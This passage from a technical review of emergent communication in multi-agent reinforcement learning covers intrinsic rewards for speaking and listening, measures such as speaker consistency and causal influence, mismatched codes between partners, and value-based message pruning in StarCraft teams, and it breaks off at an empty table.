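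The chance that a random population contains a signalling system falls quickly as the task grows. With four states, four signals and four guesses, only 24 of 65,536 combinations are signalling systems, so a random population of 256 has about a 9% chance of containing one. If it contains none, evolution has to build one from partial matches, which fails if those matches earn less than silence. DIAL's correction gives the speaker a useful direction from any listener whose estimates vary with the message, so it depends less on a speaker and listener matching by chance.

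Evolution has the advantage of working without a specified route for messages. DIAL can correct a message only if the experimenter has connected the sender's network to the receiver's during training. The senders on Bernard and colleagues' ring communicated by when they arrived at the nest, and no such connection carried that signal. Selection still produced the code because it was based on the result.

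### Rewarding agents for speaking and listening

The networks can't be wired together when each agent has to learn separately. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) kept the agents separate, as in RIAL, and added two terms to the objective that the agents learn to maximise.

They observed that agents often never escape the deadlock described earlier. Standard training makes it worse because it rewards some randomness to encourage exploration, which pushes the speaker back towards random messages.

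The term for informative speaking rewards a high mutual information between the message *m* and what the speaker has experienced, *x*:

I(*m*; *x*) = H(*m*) − H(*m* | *x*)

H is the entropy. The first term is large when the speaker uses all its messages about equally often, and the second is small when its experience determines which one it sends. Rewarding this quantity directly gave poor results, probably because the training signal becomes infinite for a speaker that always sends the same message after the same experience. Eccles and colleagues instead trained the speaker towards a moderate H(*m* | *x*), typically half the maximum.

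The reward term for attentive listening compares the listener's action probabilities with and without the messages. If a listener choosing between left and right goes left with probability 0.5 without a message and 0.8 with one, the difference is |0.8 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.5| = 0.6. The reward increases with this difference.

Neither term rewards success at the task. A speaker can be informative about something useless, and most ways of reacting to a message are harmful. The terms only give each agent something to learn from before the other has learned its part.

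Eccles and colleagues tried them on two tasks, with 50 runs per condition. In one, the speaker saw one handwritten digit and the listener saw another, and the listener had to name their sum. In the other, Treasure Hunt, one agent could find treasure at the bottom of a tunnel but not reach it, while its partner could reach it but had to search for it.

| Terms added | Digit sums: runs that communicated | Treasure Hunt: runs that communicated | Treasure Hunt: average final reward |
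|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Speaking | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

In Treasure Hunt, a run counted as communicating if its reward exceeded 13. This no-channel control is strict because 13 was the best result among 50 runs without communication.

The terms helped agents start communicating much more than they improved the communication. In Treasure Hunt runs where agents communicated, the average reward was 14.67 without the terms and 15.41 with both. Many agents settled on a limited code. In a typical run with both terms, the finder reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel, and if it wasn't, its partner searched the others. Eccles and colleagues checked that the partner used the code by replacing the finder's messages with the symbol for the rightmost tunnel. The partner then reached that tunnel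 in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 normally.

A different bonus, which rewarded the speaker for influencing the listener, did not help in either task. In the digit task, none of the 50 runs with this bonus led to communication. Eccles and colleagues explain that the message that most influences a given listener is the same whatever digit the speaker sees, so the bonus gives the speaker no reason to vary its messages.

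Montes-Gonzalez gave robots bonuses for signalling at specified times and responding in specified ways. Eccles and colleagues rewarded any dependence of messages on experience and of actions on messages, and let the task determine what the messages meant. Both studies rewarded signalling directly, so the fact that agents signalled is not evidence that signalling was useful, but the Treasure Hunt runs without a channel provide that evidence.

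### How newer systems get started

Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, gave simulated robots a channel of exactly two bits per decision and compared a sender that learned its messages with one that followed a hand-written code. In one task, two arms moved a shared object to a target that only one of them could detect. Over 25 runs, the pair succeeded 94% of the time with the hand-written sender, 56% with the learned one and 49% with no messages. The learned sender's small lead over no messages could easily be chance.

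Both senders had the same four symbols, so the channel had enough capacity. Chauhan and Bera then started the learned sender with a receiver that had already trained with the hand-written code, and success rose to 86%. The agents could use and keep a code, but could not find one from scratch. Like the resources' calls in the gridworld, the trained receiver makes listening useful before the sender has learned to signal.

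In another task, a drone saw the goal and a ground vehicle had to drive there, and they could influence each other only through messages. The learned sender succeeded in 98% of cases, and RIAL in nearly all. Agents trained without messages never succeeded, and the best hand-written controller without messages succeeded 24% of the time. Cope and McBurney's model predicts this pattern, since communication starts easily where agents earn little reward without it and seldom where they already do fairly well. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison supports the model but does not test it. The extra terms from Eccles and colleagues did not help in the drone task, where agents trained with them scored 93%, perhaps because there was no deadlock to break.

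Several other systems provide one side of the code in advance. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model writes the first protocol as program code and then revises it. In *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026), the sender develops a code in self-play before adapting it with a separate receiver.

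Another approach is to train the sender on something other than the team's reward. Martinez, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models*, trained a sender to predict what would happen next in its environment and to influence the listener's actions, but counted that influence only when results were better than expected. The failed influence bonus lacked this condition. They then froze the sender and paired it with a new listener, which learned to open a locked door and reach a goal in about 1.0 million steps, compared with 2.3 million for an agent without messages. The difference includes the benefit of the sender's earlier training, which the agent without messages did not have.

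Listeners can also learn by copying, as Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) showed in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*. In their game, a speaker picks one of 100 symbols to point out an object or picture, and the listener has to identify it. A listener that chooses wrongly learns the right answer, so it can start associating a symbol with an object even when the speaker chose the symbol arbitrarily. Each listener also learns to use the speaker's symbol when it becomes the speaker.

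This copying had a small disadvantage, much as mimicry did in the gridworld. In games using photographs of faces, groups of ten agents succeeded 97.4% of the time with copying and 98.6% without. But copying raised the probability that two agents would use the same symbol for the same scene from 68% to 83%. A shared code also helped newcomers, who needed about 10,000 games to learn the language of a group that did not copy, but fewer than 5,000 where copying was strongest.

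Agents built on language models already share a language, so they do not need to invent a code, but they still have to learn what is worth saying. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, gave each agent part of a table of ratings and asked the team to find the best option. The software had the whole table, so it could calculate how much each statement helped. If a true rating raises the probability of the right answer from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners, it is worth one bit to each, and the speaker's reward starts from two bits. An agent earns nothing for repeating what everyone knows and is penalized for inventing a rating.

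Eccles and colleagues' speaking term rewards any information, but this one rewards only information that brings the listeners closer to the right answer. Chen and colleagues also rewarded agents for using what they heard. After this training, each of three language models did better on all seven collaboration tasks it had not seen.

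## Matrix games: messages that predict actions but influence nobody

Eccles and colleagues rewarded informative speaking and attentive listening with separate terms. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that ordinary training can produce the speaking without the listening. Their agents' messages predicted the senders' next actions but rarely changed what the listeners did.

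### Two learners and a table of payoffs

In a matrix game, two agents choose their actions at the same time, and a table gives each agent's payoff for every combination. Lowe and colleagues let the agents first exchange messages that don't affect the payoffs. In each round, the software picks one agent at random to send a symbol, the other replies, and then both act. Both agents see all the payoffs and both messages, but they remember nothing from earlier rounds. Their payoffs differ, so their interests overlap only partly.

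The tables had two, four or eight actions per player, and the agents could choose among four, six or ten symbols. Each agent was a small neural network with two layers, followed by separate outputs for the action and the message. As in MAPPO, training made actions and messages more probable when they led to more reward than predicted.

Agents that played with the same payoff table in every round did not learn to signal. In one such game, Battle of the Sexes, the players earn 2 and 1 if they both choose the opera, 1 and 2 if they both choose the fight, and nothing if they choose differently. The agents averaged 1.5 each, the highest average possible, and their messages were unrelated to their actions. Each agent could adapt directly to the other's habits, so they could coordinate without messages.

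Lowe and colleagues then made the other player harder to predict by drawing every payoff anew each round from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3. With this change, the messages became related to the actions.

### Signalling, listening and three ways to measure them

Lowe and colleagues define positive signalling and positive listening loosely. An agent signals if the sequence of messages it sends depends statistically on its observations or actions. It listens if some message changes its expected course of behaviour, compared with receiving a zero in its place. A lamp wired at random to a robot's food sensor would satisfy the definition of signalling, so it is more useful to measure how strongly agents signal and listen.

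*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) tightens the definition of listening by counting how many alternative messages would have changed the agent's action. An agent that reacts the same way to every symbol, and differently only to silence, scores low.

*Speaker consistency* measures signalling. It is the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and the same agent's next action *a*:

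SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(*a*, *m*) × ln [p(*a*, *m*) / (p(*a*) p(*m*))]

The probabilities come from counting how often each message and action occur together over many games. The result is 0 if the message gives no information about the action. Its maximum is the logarithm of the number of actions, which is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 for two actions.

*Instantaneous coordination* uses the same formula, but *a* is now the other agent's action. The measure comes from *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018). It can fail to detect a listener that uses every message, because it pools games in which the same message should lead to different actions.

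Suppose that a speaker always announces its action truthfully and chooses each of its two actions half the time. In half the rounds, the listener earns 1 for matching the speaker's action, and in the other half it earns 1 for choosing the opposite. The best listener behaves as follows:

| Listener's payoffs reward | Message | Listener's action | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | "1" | 1 | 1/4 |
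| Matching | "2" | 2 | 1/4 |
| Choosing the opposite | "1" | 2 | 1/4 |
| Choosing the opposite | "2" | 1 | 1/4 |

Each of the four message-action pairs occurs in a quarter of all rounds. This equals the product of the separate probabilities, 1/2 × 1/2, so every logarithm is ln 1 and instantaneous coordination is 0. Yet the listener earns 1 in every round, compared with an average of 0.5 if it could not hear the speaker.

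The *causal influence of communication* avoids the problem by treating each game separately. The experimenter keeps the payoffs *g* fixed, feeds the listener every possible message in turn, and reads off the probability of each action from its network:

CIC = average over games of Σₘ Σₐ p(*m*) p(*a* | *g*, *m*) × ln [p(*a* | *g*, *m*) / p(*a* | *g*)]

In the example, the message fully determines the action within each game, so the causal influence is ln 2, the maximum.

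Changing the message by hand also avoids false positives. Suppose action 1 is best for both players in half the games and action 2 in the rest. The speaker names the better action, but the listener ignores the message and chooses that action from the payoffs. Message and action always agree, so instantaneous coordination is 0.693. Causal influence is 0, because changing the message doesn't change the listener's action.

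### Where the correlation came from

In two-action games with random payoffs, speaker consistency was about 0.2. A speaker that used both actions equally often would get this score if its symbol predicted its action 81% of the time. When agents sent symbols at random, the score was 0.001.

Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents under three altered conditions. In the first, a random symbol replaced every message before the agents saw it, throughout training. In the second, training never updated the weights of the message output. In the third, each agent had separate networks for acting and speaking.

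| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Every received message random | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for acting and speaking | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Speaker consistency was just as high when agents could not receive each other's messages. In that case, the consistency could not have come from messages helping a listener.

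The shared layers caused the consistency. To choose actions well, a network has to learn an internal representation that separates the games in which it will play action 1 from those in which it will play action 2. The message output is computed from the same representation. Suppose the representation is one number, +1 before action 1 and −1 before action 2, and the message output scores four symbols by multiplying that number by four random weights, 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.4. Before action 1 the scores equal the weights, so the agent sends the first symbol, which has the highest score. Before action 2 the signs flip, and the agent sends the fourth. Its messages predict its actions perfectly, although they were not trained to.

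Lowe and colleagues found the same pattern when agents played repeatedly, remembered the last five rounds and learned with a different algorithm. Speaker consistency was 0.169 with normal messages, 0.195 with random ones and 0.016 with separate networks.

They suggest that this may happen wherever actions and messages share layers, which is common in reinforcement learning. It could not have happened this way in Floreano and colleagues' foraging robots, because their sensors fed the tracks and the lamp through separate weights.

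Scrambling messages throughout training also serves as a no-channel control that keeps the networks' size and kind of input the same. With two actions, the agents earned 1.43 with real messages and 1.42 with random ones. With four actions they earned 1.63 and 1.60, and with eight, 1.12 and 1.13. These differences are well within the variation between runs. The control may slightly understate a channel's contribution, because two players that see the same random symbol can use it to coordinate, as drivers use a traffic light.

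### A floor that should have been zero

Lowe and colleagues also measured causal influence directly over 1,000 test games and compared it with its value when changing the message has no effect.

| Actions | Symbols | Value with no effect | Average | Excess | Games within 2% of the no-effect value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 0.022 | 89.3% |
| 4 | 6 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 0.005 | 97.9% |
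| 8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0.000 | 99.9% |

The no-effect values are odd, because a mutual information is zero when the message has no effect. Jaques and colleagues write it as a weighted average over messages:

I = Σₘ p(*m*) × D(*m*), where D(*m*) = Σₐ p(*a* | *m*) × ln [p(*a* | *m*) / p(*a*)]

D(*m*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a message moves the listener's action probabilities from their average. If the listener plays action 1 with probability 0.8 after one message and 0.2 after the other, and the two messages are equally common, the average is 0.5 and D(*m*) is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.19 for each message.

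The divergence can't be negative. Since ln *x* is never greater than *x* − 1,

−D(*m*) = Σₐ p(*a* | *m*) × ln [p(*a*) / p(*a* | *m*)] ≤ Σₐ [p(*a*) − p(*a* | *m*)] = 0

Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, which makes the last sum zero. The divergence is exactly zero when the message leaves the action probabilities unchanged. Messages should therefore have a causal influence of 0 on a listener that ignores them.

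The reported floors are instead ln 4, ln 6 and ln 10, the logarithms of the number of symbols. They are also too large to be mutual information, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions. With two actions the limit is 0.693, half the reported floor of ln 4.

Lowe and colleagues do not explain the floor, and the algorithm they print would give zero. Their reported numbers would result if the calculation weighted all symbols equally and divided by the symbol's probability one extra time. This would add the logarithm of the number of symbols to every result, so the excess over the floor would be the true mutual information.

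On this reading, the average influence with two actions was 0.022, about 3% of the maximum, but it may have been spread unevenly. If the 10.7% of games further from the floor accounted for all of it, their average influence would have been about 0.21, or 30% of the maximum. Some listeners may therefore have responded clearly to messages in a few games. With eight actions there was practically no influence.

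### Why nobody listened

A message that predicts the other player's action can be useful even if it became predictive by accident. To find out why the agents ignored such messages, Lowe and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict a player's action from the information its opponent had. Leaving out the message did not significantly reduce the classifiers' accuracy, because the player's likely action could already be predicted from the payoffs.

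Montes-Gonzalez's robots also had no use for messages when they could sense the direction of the food, and stopped signalling. The agents in the matrix games kept sending informative messages because the shared layers produced them as a by-product.

Language models can also exchange messages that repeat what both sides know. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents built on GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 played four matrix games. In one version, each agent had to send its partner ten numbers before choosing. All four models mostly sent a few values, and the most common one was usually a payoff from the game. In the game Snowdrift, an agent told to be cooperative often sent ten 3s, the reward for mutual cooperation, and a selfish partner replied with ten 5s, the reward for exploiting a cooperator.

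These listeners did respond to the numbers. For each combination of model, game and personalities, Buscemi and colleagues tested whether an agent's choice in a single-round game was related to the number it had received most often. The relation was significant in 21 of 60 combinations when the agents were told to send a message in numbers, in 23 of 57 when they were told only to output random numbers, and in none of 53 when the software supplied random numbers. Chance alone would produce about three in each group.

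Testing each game separately avoids the failure of instantaneous coordination in the example above, but the test is still observational. The second agent writes its numbers after seeing the first agent's, so its reply may reflect what the first agent was already inclined to do. The first agent's choice would then be related to the reply even if the first agent ignored it. Replacing the reply by hand before the first agent chooses would show whether the reply affects the choice.

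Even when agents responded to the numerical messages, the messages did not help. When a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent played the Prisoner's Dilemma once, they cooperated in 49% of their choices without messages and 34% with numerical ones. The numbers also predicted actions poorly. In 18 of 50 Stag Hunt runs with such a pair, the cooperative agent sent ten 4s and the selfish agent sent ten 3s. The cooperative agent then cooperated in nine of these runs and defected in the other nine.

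### What each measure can establish

Lowe and colleagues classify the measures by whether they are sufficient or necessary. A positive result on a measure that is sufficient for listening proves that listening is present, and a negative result on a necessary one rules it out.

| Measure | Sufficient for signalling | Necessary for signalling | Sufficient for listening | Necessary for listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
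| Speaker consistency | Yes | No | No | No |
| Context independence (one symbol for each concept) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Entropy of the messages | No | No | No | No |
| Instantaneous coordination | No | No | Yes | No |
| Size of the weights on incoming messages | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gain in reward from adding the channel | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Inspecting the messages by eye | Yes | Yes | No | No |
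| Causal influence | No | No | Yes | Yes |

When both players see the payoffs, a high instantaneous coordination score does not prove that the listener is using the messages. In the false-alarm example, the listener scored the maximum while ignoring the speaker. Lowe and colleagues themselves warn that listening is difficult to detect without intervening.

A gain in reward is enough to establish signalling only if the channel reveals nothing except what the agents choose to send. For example, Mitri and colleagues' robots had lamps that flashed at random, and these revealed where the food was without any robot signalling. An agent can also benefit from hearing itself over the channel, as Nunley's self-regulatory callers did.

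The foraging colonies that signalled at poison show that agents can signal and listen without any apparent gain in reward. Jaques and colleagues argue that a listener trained only on its own reward will respond to a message only if the message helps it. Among their agents, those influenced more by messages did earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in another. But the unrelated foraging robots kept responding to signals that left them worse off.

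For testing trained agents, Lowe and colleagues prefer causal measures to silencing, since a network deprived of messages may fail only because its input is unfamiliar. Another solution is to replace the message with one that is equally familiar but uninformative. With Wu and Xiao's agents, correcting messages raised accuracy by 7.9 percentage points over messages from other episodes with the same mix of symbols. The gain over silence was about the same, so it came from the content of the messages and not from the disturbance that silence causes.

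### Would the measures detect a code based on timing?

The agents on the ring in *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* are a hard test for this advice, because the receiver learned the food's location mainly from when the signal reached it. The sender's output hardly varied, and the information appears only in the sequence that the receiver perceives. A measure that compared the output's amplitude with the sender's movements or the food's location would therefore be close to zero. Read literally, Lowe and colleagues' definition concerns the messages an agent sends, so by that definition the sender was barely signalling.

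Causal influence, as Lowe and colleagues calculated it, could also miss the code. It measures how changing one message affects the listener's next action, but a receiver on the ring could perceive a signal early in the trial and act on it many steps later. Causal influence is therefore necessary for listening only if it is measured over enough time. Lowe and colleagues propose a version that would try a few messages and follow the listeners' behaviour over many steps, but they leave it for later work.

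Jaques and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their one-step measures. They also found that influence was rare in their games, where five agents collected apples. An agent's influence exceeded its average in fewer than 10% of time steps, and instantaneous coordination was high only at those moments. An average over a whole game can therefore hide the effect of a message that matters only once.

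Jaques and colleagues rewarded one agent for influencing others, and it developed a code that no measure of messages could have detected, because the agent had no message channel. It moved only when it was going for an apple and otherwise stood still, so its movement showed the others whether there were apples outside their view.

In a text conversation, a message may take effect much later. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) proposes measuring one speaker's influence on another in such conversations by masking parts of a language model's attention.

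Three of the tests would have worked on the ring. The first is the gain in reward, which the no-channel control measured. The second is the definition of positive listening, which works because it compares whole courses of behaviour with and without the signal. The third is a check of the weights on incoming messages, which would correctly have failed to rule out listening. This check is reliable only where the agents have no other way to perceive each other. Quinn's robots had no message input, and they coordinated through their distance sensors.

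### Perfect coordination without a shared code

Two agents can pass every test in the table and still use their signals differently. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a Lewis signalling game with the players in separate rooms. The sender sees whether a lamp is red or green but never sees the receiver's action. The receiver opens or closes a switch but never sees the lamp. Neither knows which action is correct for which colour. The agents take turns in the two roles.

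Suppose the switch should be opened for red and closed for green. Agent A sends X for red and Y for green, and agent B opens the switch on X and closes it on Y. When they change roles, B sends Y for red and X for green, and A opens the switch on Y and closes it on X. They succeed every time, even though A sends X to get the switch opened but closes it when it receives X.

The pair has two codes, one for each direction, and they form independently because each agent keeps separate records of the states in which it sent a signal and the actions it took on hearing one. If each direction settles on a code by chance, the codes should agree about half the time. After 10,000 episodes, pairs earned the maximum reward, and in 49% of episodes the receiver did what the sender would have done on hearing the same signal. The agents always matched in this way in about 40% of the 1,000 repetitions and never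 did in another 40%.

Kondylidis and colleagues then changed who could interact and continued for another 10,000 episodes.

| Population | Reward | Receiver acted as the sender would have | Change | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.00 | 49% | A third agent joins | 0.80 |
| Three agents, all interacting | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 |
| Three agents, two of whom never interact | 0.99 | 50% | Those two begin to interact | 0.71 |

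A newcomer fails with a mismatched pair because A and B read the same signals in opposite ways, so only one of them can read whatever code the newcomer sends. A and B also send opposite codes, and the newcomer can learn to read only one. To fix this, A or B would have to give up a code that already works between them, which lowers the reward at first.

Three agents who all interact from the start avoid the problem. Both B and C have to understand A's signals, so B and C must read signals the same way. Both A and C have to understand B's signals, so A and C must also read signals the same way. All three therefore share one way of reading signals, and each has to send signals that fit it.

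A larger population does not help if some of its members never meet. In a version with four agents in two groups, members of the same group never interacted during the first phase. Their signals became more alike than those of the population as a whole (0.86 against 0.64, where 1 is full agreement) because they had adapted to the same partners. But each agent had learned to interpret the other group's signals, so members of the same group often failed once they were paired. Their average reward after the change was only 0.68.

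Evolved clones all send and read signals with the same weights, so they cannot have this mismatch. But their signals may still be misread outside the team. For example, a robot from a colony that signals at poison would move away from the lights of a colony that signals at food.

### Testing agents with strangers

Pairing agents that trained separately tests whether they have learned to communicate in general or only with a particular partner. Cope and Schoots did this with a game that gives new partners a chance to agree on a code. A teacher and a student first see the same three items, one after another, and the teacher sends a symbol with each. The teacher then sees one of the items again, this time without the student seeing it, and sends a symbol so the student can name the item. A student that remembers the demonstration can succeed with any teacher that uses a different symbol for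 each item.

Each of six agents trained by playing both roles itself, and all reached perfect scores. Paired with one another, they were right only 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Each had stored a fixed code in its weights and did not need the demonstration. In training, the student could learn about the hidden item only from the messages, so a perfect score required both signalling and listening. The presence of signalling and listening therefore does not show that a code will work with other partners.

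Cope and Schoots then disturbed the channel during training. One method relabelled the symbols at random in each episode and kept the new labels fixed until the episode ended, so agents could still rely on the demonstration but not on a memorised code. Agents trained this way succeeded with unfamiliar partners 96% of the time. Lowe and colleagues' scrambling, by contrast, replaced every message independently, so agents could learn nothing from the messages.

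Relabelling trained the student more than the teacher. A teacher can keep using one fixed code, because the software changes the labels consistently. These teachers did not adapt when Cope and Schoots gave them a random code to follow. The second method replaced single symbols at random during the demonstration, so a teacher had to notice which symbol the student had received and use that one later. With a 30% chance of replacement, strangers succeeded 98% of the time and teachers mostly adapted to the altered code.

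When the software replaced every symbol, success with strangers fell to 49%. These teachers never had to invent distinct symbols, because the software always supplied them. When they met strangers over an undisturbed channel, they often used the same symbol for different items.

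## StarCraft teams: cutting messages until performance falls

Causal influence, the measure that worked best in the matrix games, shows how much a message changes what a listener does, but not whether the change helps the team. In *MUTE*, Zuo, Huang and colleagues (2026) valued each message by its effect on the team's expected return. They trained teams with no limit on messages, then removed the messages that added little and checked whether the teams still won.

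Most of the tests in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026) are battles from StarCraft II, a strategy video game. Each agent controls one unit and sees only its surroundings. The team shares a single reward, based on damage to the enemy and on winning. In the battle 1o_2r_vs_4r, a flying scout that cannot attack and two fighters face four enemies. According to the paper, only the scout knows where the enemies are.

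The team first learned to play with unlimited messages for two million time steps. A separate network was then trained for half a million steps to estimate each message's value. In the last 1.5 million steps, the team learned to do without low-value messages.

### What one message is worth

At each time step, every agent broadcasts a list of numbers that it computes from what it has seen so far. A further network, written Q, predicts the return that will follow if the team takes a given combination of actions. The *counterfactual message value* of agent *i*'s message is

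ΔQᵢ = Q(*a*) − Q(*ã*)

Here *a* is the team's actual combination of actions, and *ã* is the combination that results when the sender keeps its action but its team-mates choose again with that one message masked.

Suppose Q predicts a return of 10 if two units attack the same enemy and 6 if only one does. After the first unit's message, the second always joins the attack. Without the message it joins half the time, for an average predicted return of 8, so the message is worth 2. If the message had only moved the second unit from one target to an equally good one, its causal influence would be high but its value would be 0. A misleading message has a negative value. Zuo and colleagues argue that selecting the messages most closely related to the listener's actions may keep misleading ones.

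Q assumes that the team communicates normally from the next time step on, so ΔQ measures the harm from losing a message once, not from silencing the sender for a whole battle. A warning that the sender repeats at every step may look worthless each time, because the next repetition soon makes up for the loss.

Calculating every value exactly takes about *N*(*N* − 1) network evaluations per time step for *N* agents, or about 90 for a team of ten. Zuo and colleagues therefore trained an estimator to predict all the values in one pass, minimising its squared error against exactly calculated values. The estimator takes all the messages as input because a message's value depends on what the others contain. Adding the full game state to its input did not raise win rates in any of three tasks, and in two of them the team sent more messages.

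### Removing messages and holding behaviour in place

In the last phase, training minimises the sum of two terms, one of which is a penalty on every message whose estimated value is below the running average of all estimates. This penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in the message, which pushes each number towards zero at a constant rate. A penalty on the squares would push less as the numbers shrank, leaving small messages in place. When Zuo and colleagues tried squares in a task called Hallway, the agents still sent 31% of their messages and won 54% of the time, compared with 3% and 100% with absolute values.

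Even when every message is useful, some always fall below the average, so the penalty alone would remove too many. The other term, *behavioural anchoring*, counteracts this. Zuo and colleagues froze a copy of the trained team and penalised each agent for squared differences between its current estimates of its actions' values and the frozen copy's estimates. When an agent loses a message it needed, its estimates move away from the old ones, which raises this term. The reward plays no direct part in this phase, in which the agents learn to behave as they did before with fewer messages.

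Without anchoring, the win rate in the battle MMM2 fell from about 95% to below 30%. In another battle, the team won about 80% of the time when the estimator selected which messages to remove, but only about 50% when Zuo and colleagues removed the same number at random. This comparison is their best evidence that the estimator can identify which messages matter.

### How much communication remained

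Zuo and colleagues summarise the reduction in messages as 80% to 90%, though their results for single tasks range from 77% to 99%. The table gives averages over five training runs with 95% confidence margins.

| Task | What the team has to do | Win rate | Messages still sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Four agents reach the ends of their corridors at the same moment | 100% ± 10 | 3% |
| Hallway Group | Seven agents do this in two groups, one after the other | 100% ± 8 | 10% |
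| Traffic Junction | Ten cars cross without colliding or seeing one another | 84% ± 3 | 2% |
| Traffic Junction, hard | Twenty cars cross a larger road network | 65% ± 6 | 5% |
| 1o_10b_vs_1r | A scout and ten exploding units beat one enemy | 74% ± 4 | 8% |
| 1o_2r_vs_4r | A scout and two fighters beat four enemies | 81% ± 9 | 23% |
| MMM2 | Ten mixed units beat twelve | 86% ± 5 | 2% |
| Corridor | Six units beat 24 in a narrow passage | 72% ± 27 | 1% |
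| Terran 10v10 | Ten units of random types beat ten others | 57% ± 7 | 5% |
| Zerg 10v10 | The same with another kind of army | 55% ± 3 | 3% |

In Hallway and Hallway Group, the pruned teams won as often as MASIA, the system with unlimited messages that MUTE builds on. Pruning did hurt performance in 1o_10b_vs_1r, where, in a separate comparison, the pruned team won 77% of games and teams with full communication won 87% to 89%. The teams with full communication had also trained on the reward for four million steps, compared with two million for the pruned team, which may explain part of the gap.

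The agents kept learning for 1.5 million steps while the messages disappeared, so they had time to find other ways to coordinate. A high win rate after pruning therefore does not show that the original team could have done without those messages. It also does not show that the remaining messages contribute anything, since agents that trained without any channel won 77% of the time in Corridor, slightly more than the pruned team.

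Raising the threshold to twice the average value removed all communication in three battles, which gives a rough test of what the last messages contributed. In Zerg 10v10, the team won 54% of games without messages and 55% with 3% of them. In Terran 10v10, it won 48% without messages and 57% with the few that had survived the lower threshold, but the margins overlap. In 1o_10b_vs_1r, it won 39% without messages and 74% with 8% of them. Only this last battle gives clear evidence that the surviving messages helped, and even there the stricter pruning may have disrupted learning in other ways.

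### A limit on the lost return

Zuo and colleagues prove that pruning can cost the team only so much return:

lost return ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × average of [2ε + *K*(λ + δ) + *L* × Σ‖*m*ᵢ‖²]

*K* is the number of messages removed, λ is the value below which training removes a message, and δ is the estimator's largest error. ε is the largest difference between the value predictions of the original and pruned teams. γ, the discount factor, sets the weight of later rewards, ‖*m*ᵢ‖² is the squared size of a removed message, and *L* limits how sharply the team's value can curve as messages change.

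If messages never interacted, removing *K* of them would lower the value by at most *K*(λ + δ). Removing two together may lower it by more than the two separate reductions combined, so the proof limits the excess by assuming that the value is a smooth function of the messages. Such a function differs from its straight-line approximation by at most *L*/2 times the squared size of the change. The proof applies this limit once to the joint removal and once to the separate removals, and the two errors add up to the last term.

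The assumption is doubtful for these teams because units choose among a few distinct actions. The value is not smooth where a tiny change in a message makes a unit retreat instead of attack.

The theorem's limit on lost return is also loose. Zuo and colleagues measured differences of 0.15 to 0.48 for ε. With a γ of 0.99, the term 2ε alone would allow a loss of 30 to 96 points of return, but the StarCraft benchmark normally scales rewards so that a team can earn at most 20. So the evidence that pruned teams still play well is their win rates, not the theorem.

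### Two copies of the same message

Valuing messages one at a time has the same problem as Nunley's removal of channels one at a time. If two units send the same warning, worth 4 to the team, each copy has a value of 0 because the other would still arrive. A rule that deleted every low-value message would therefore delete both copies.

Zuo and colleagues argue that the two training terms together prevent this. For example, suppose each copy has a size of 1 and losing the warning adds 5 to the weighted anchoring term. The total penalty is then 2 with both copies, 1 with one copy and 5 with neither, so training should settle on one copy. Once the other is gone, keeping the remaining copy lowers the total penalty by 4, and an estimator that takes all the messages as input can detect this.

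The argument works only if losing the warning hurts the team more than the penalty for sending it. It also leaves out cases where both senders keep sending, but more weakly. Because the penalty adds up absolute sizes, two copies at half strength incur the same penalty as one at full strength. If listeners can combine two weak copies, the penalty doesn't favour silencing one of the senders. Planting duplicate messages in a trained team would test what happens, but Zuo and colleagues offer only the argument.

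*Efficient Multi-Agent Communication via Shapley Message Value* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) had pruned messages by their Shapley value instead. This gives each copy of the warning a value of 2, so the method tends to make the opposite error and keep both. A team's messages have too many subsets to test them all, so the method estimates the values from samples, and Zuo and colleagues criticise these estimates as noisy. In MMM2 it still used about half the messages, while MUTE used 2%. The two systems also train differently, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the way they value messages.

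### Limiting the channel from the start

Zuo and colleagues justify cutting messages later, rather than from the start of training, with a trial in the battle 1o_2r_vs_4r. The lower the communication rate imposed from the start, the worse the teams did. Agents in such teams have to learn how to cooperate while also learning when to stay silent. But the trial covered only this battle and one million steps.

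In a longer comparison, each method ran for four million steps. Some teams could choose to send nothing, and some were penalized for each message throughout training.

| Training | 1o_10b_vs_1r: wins (messages sent) | Hallway: wins (messages sent) | 1o_2r_vs_4r: wins (messages sent) |
|---|---|---|---|
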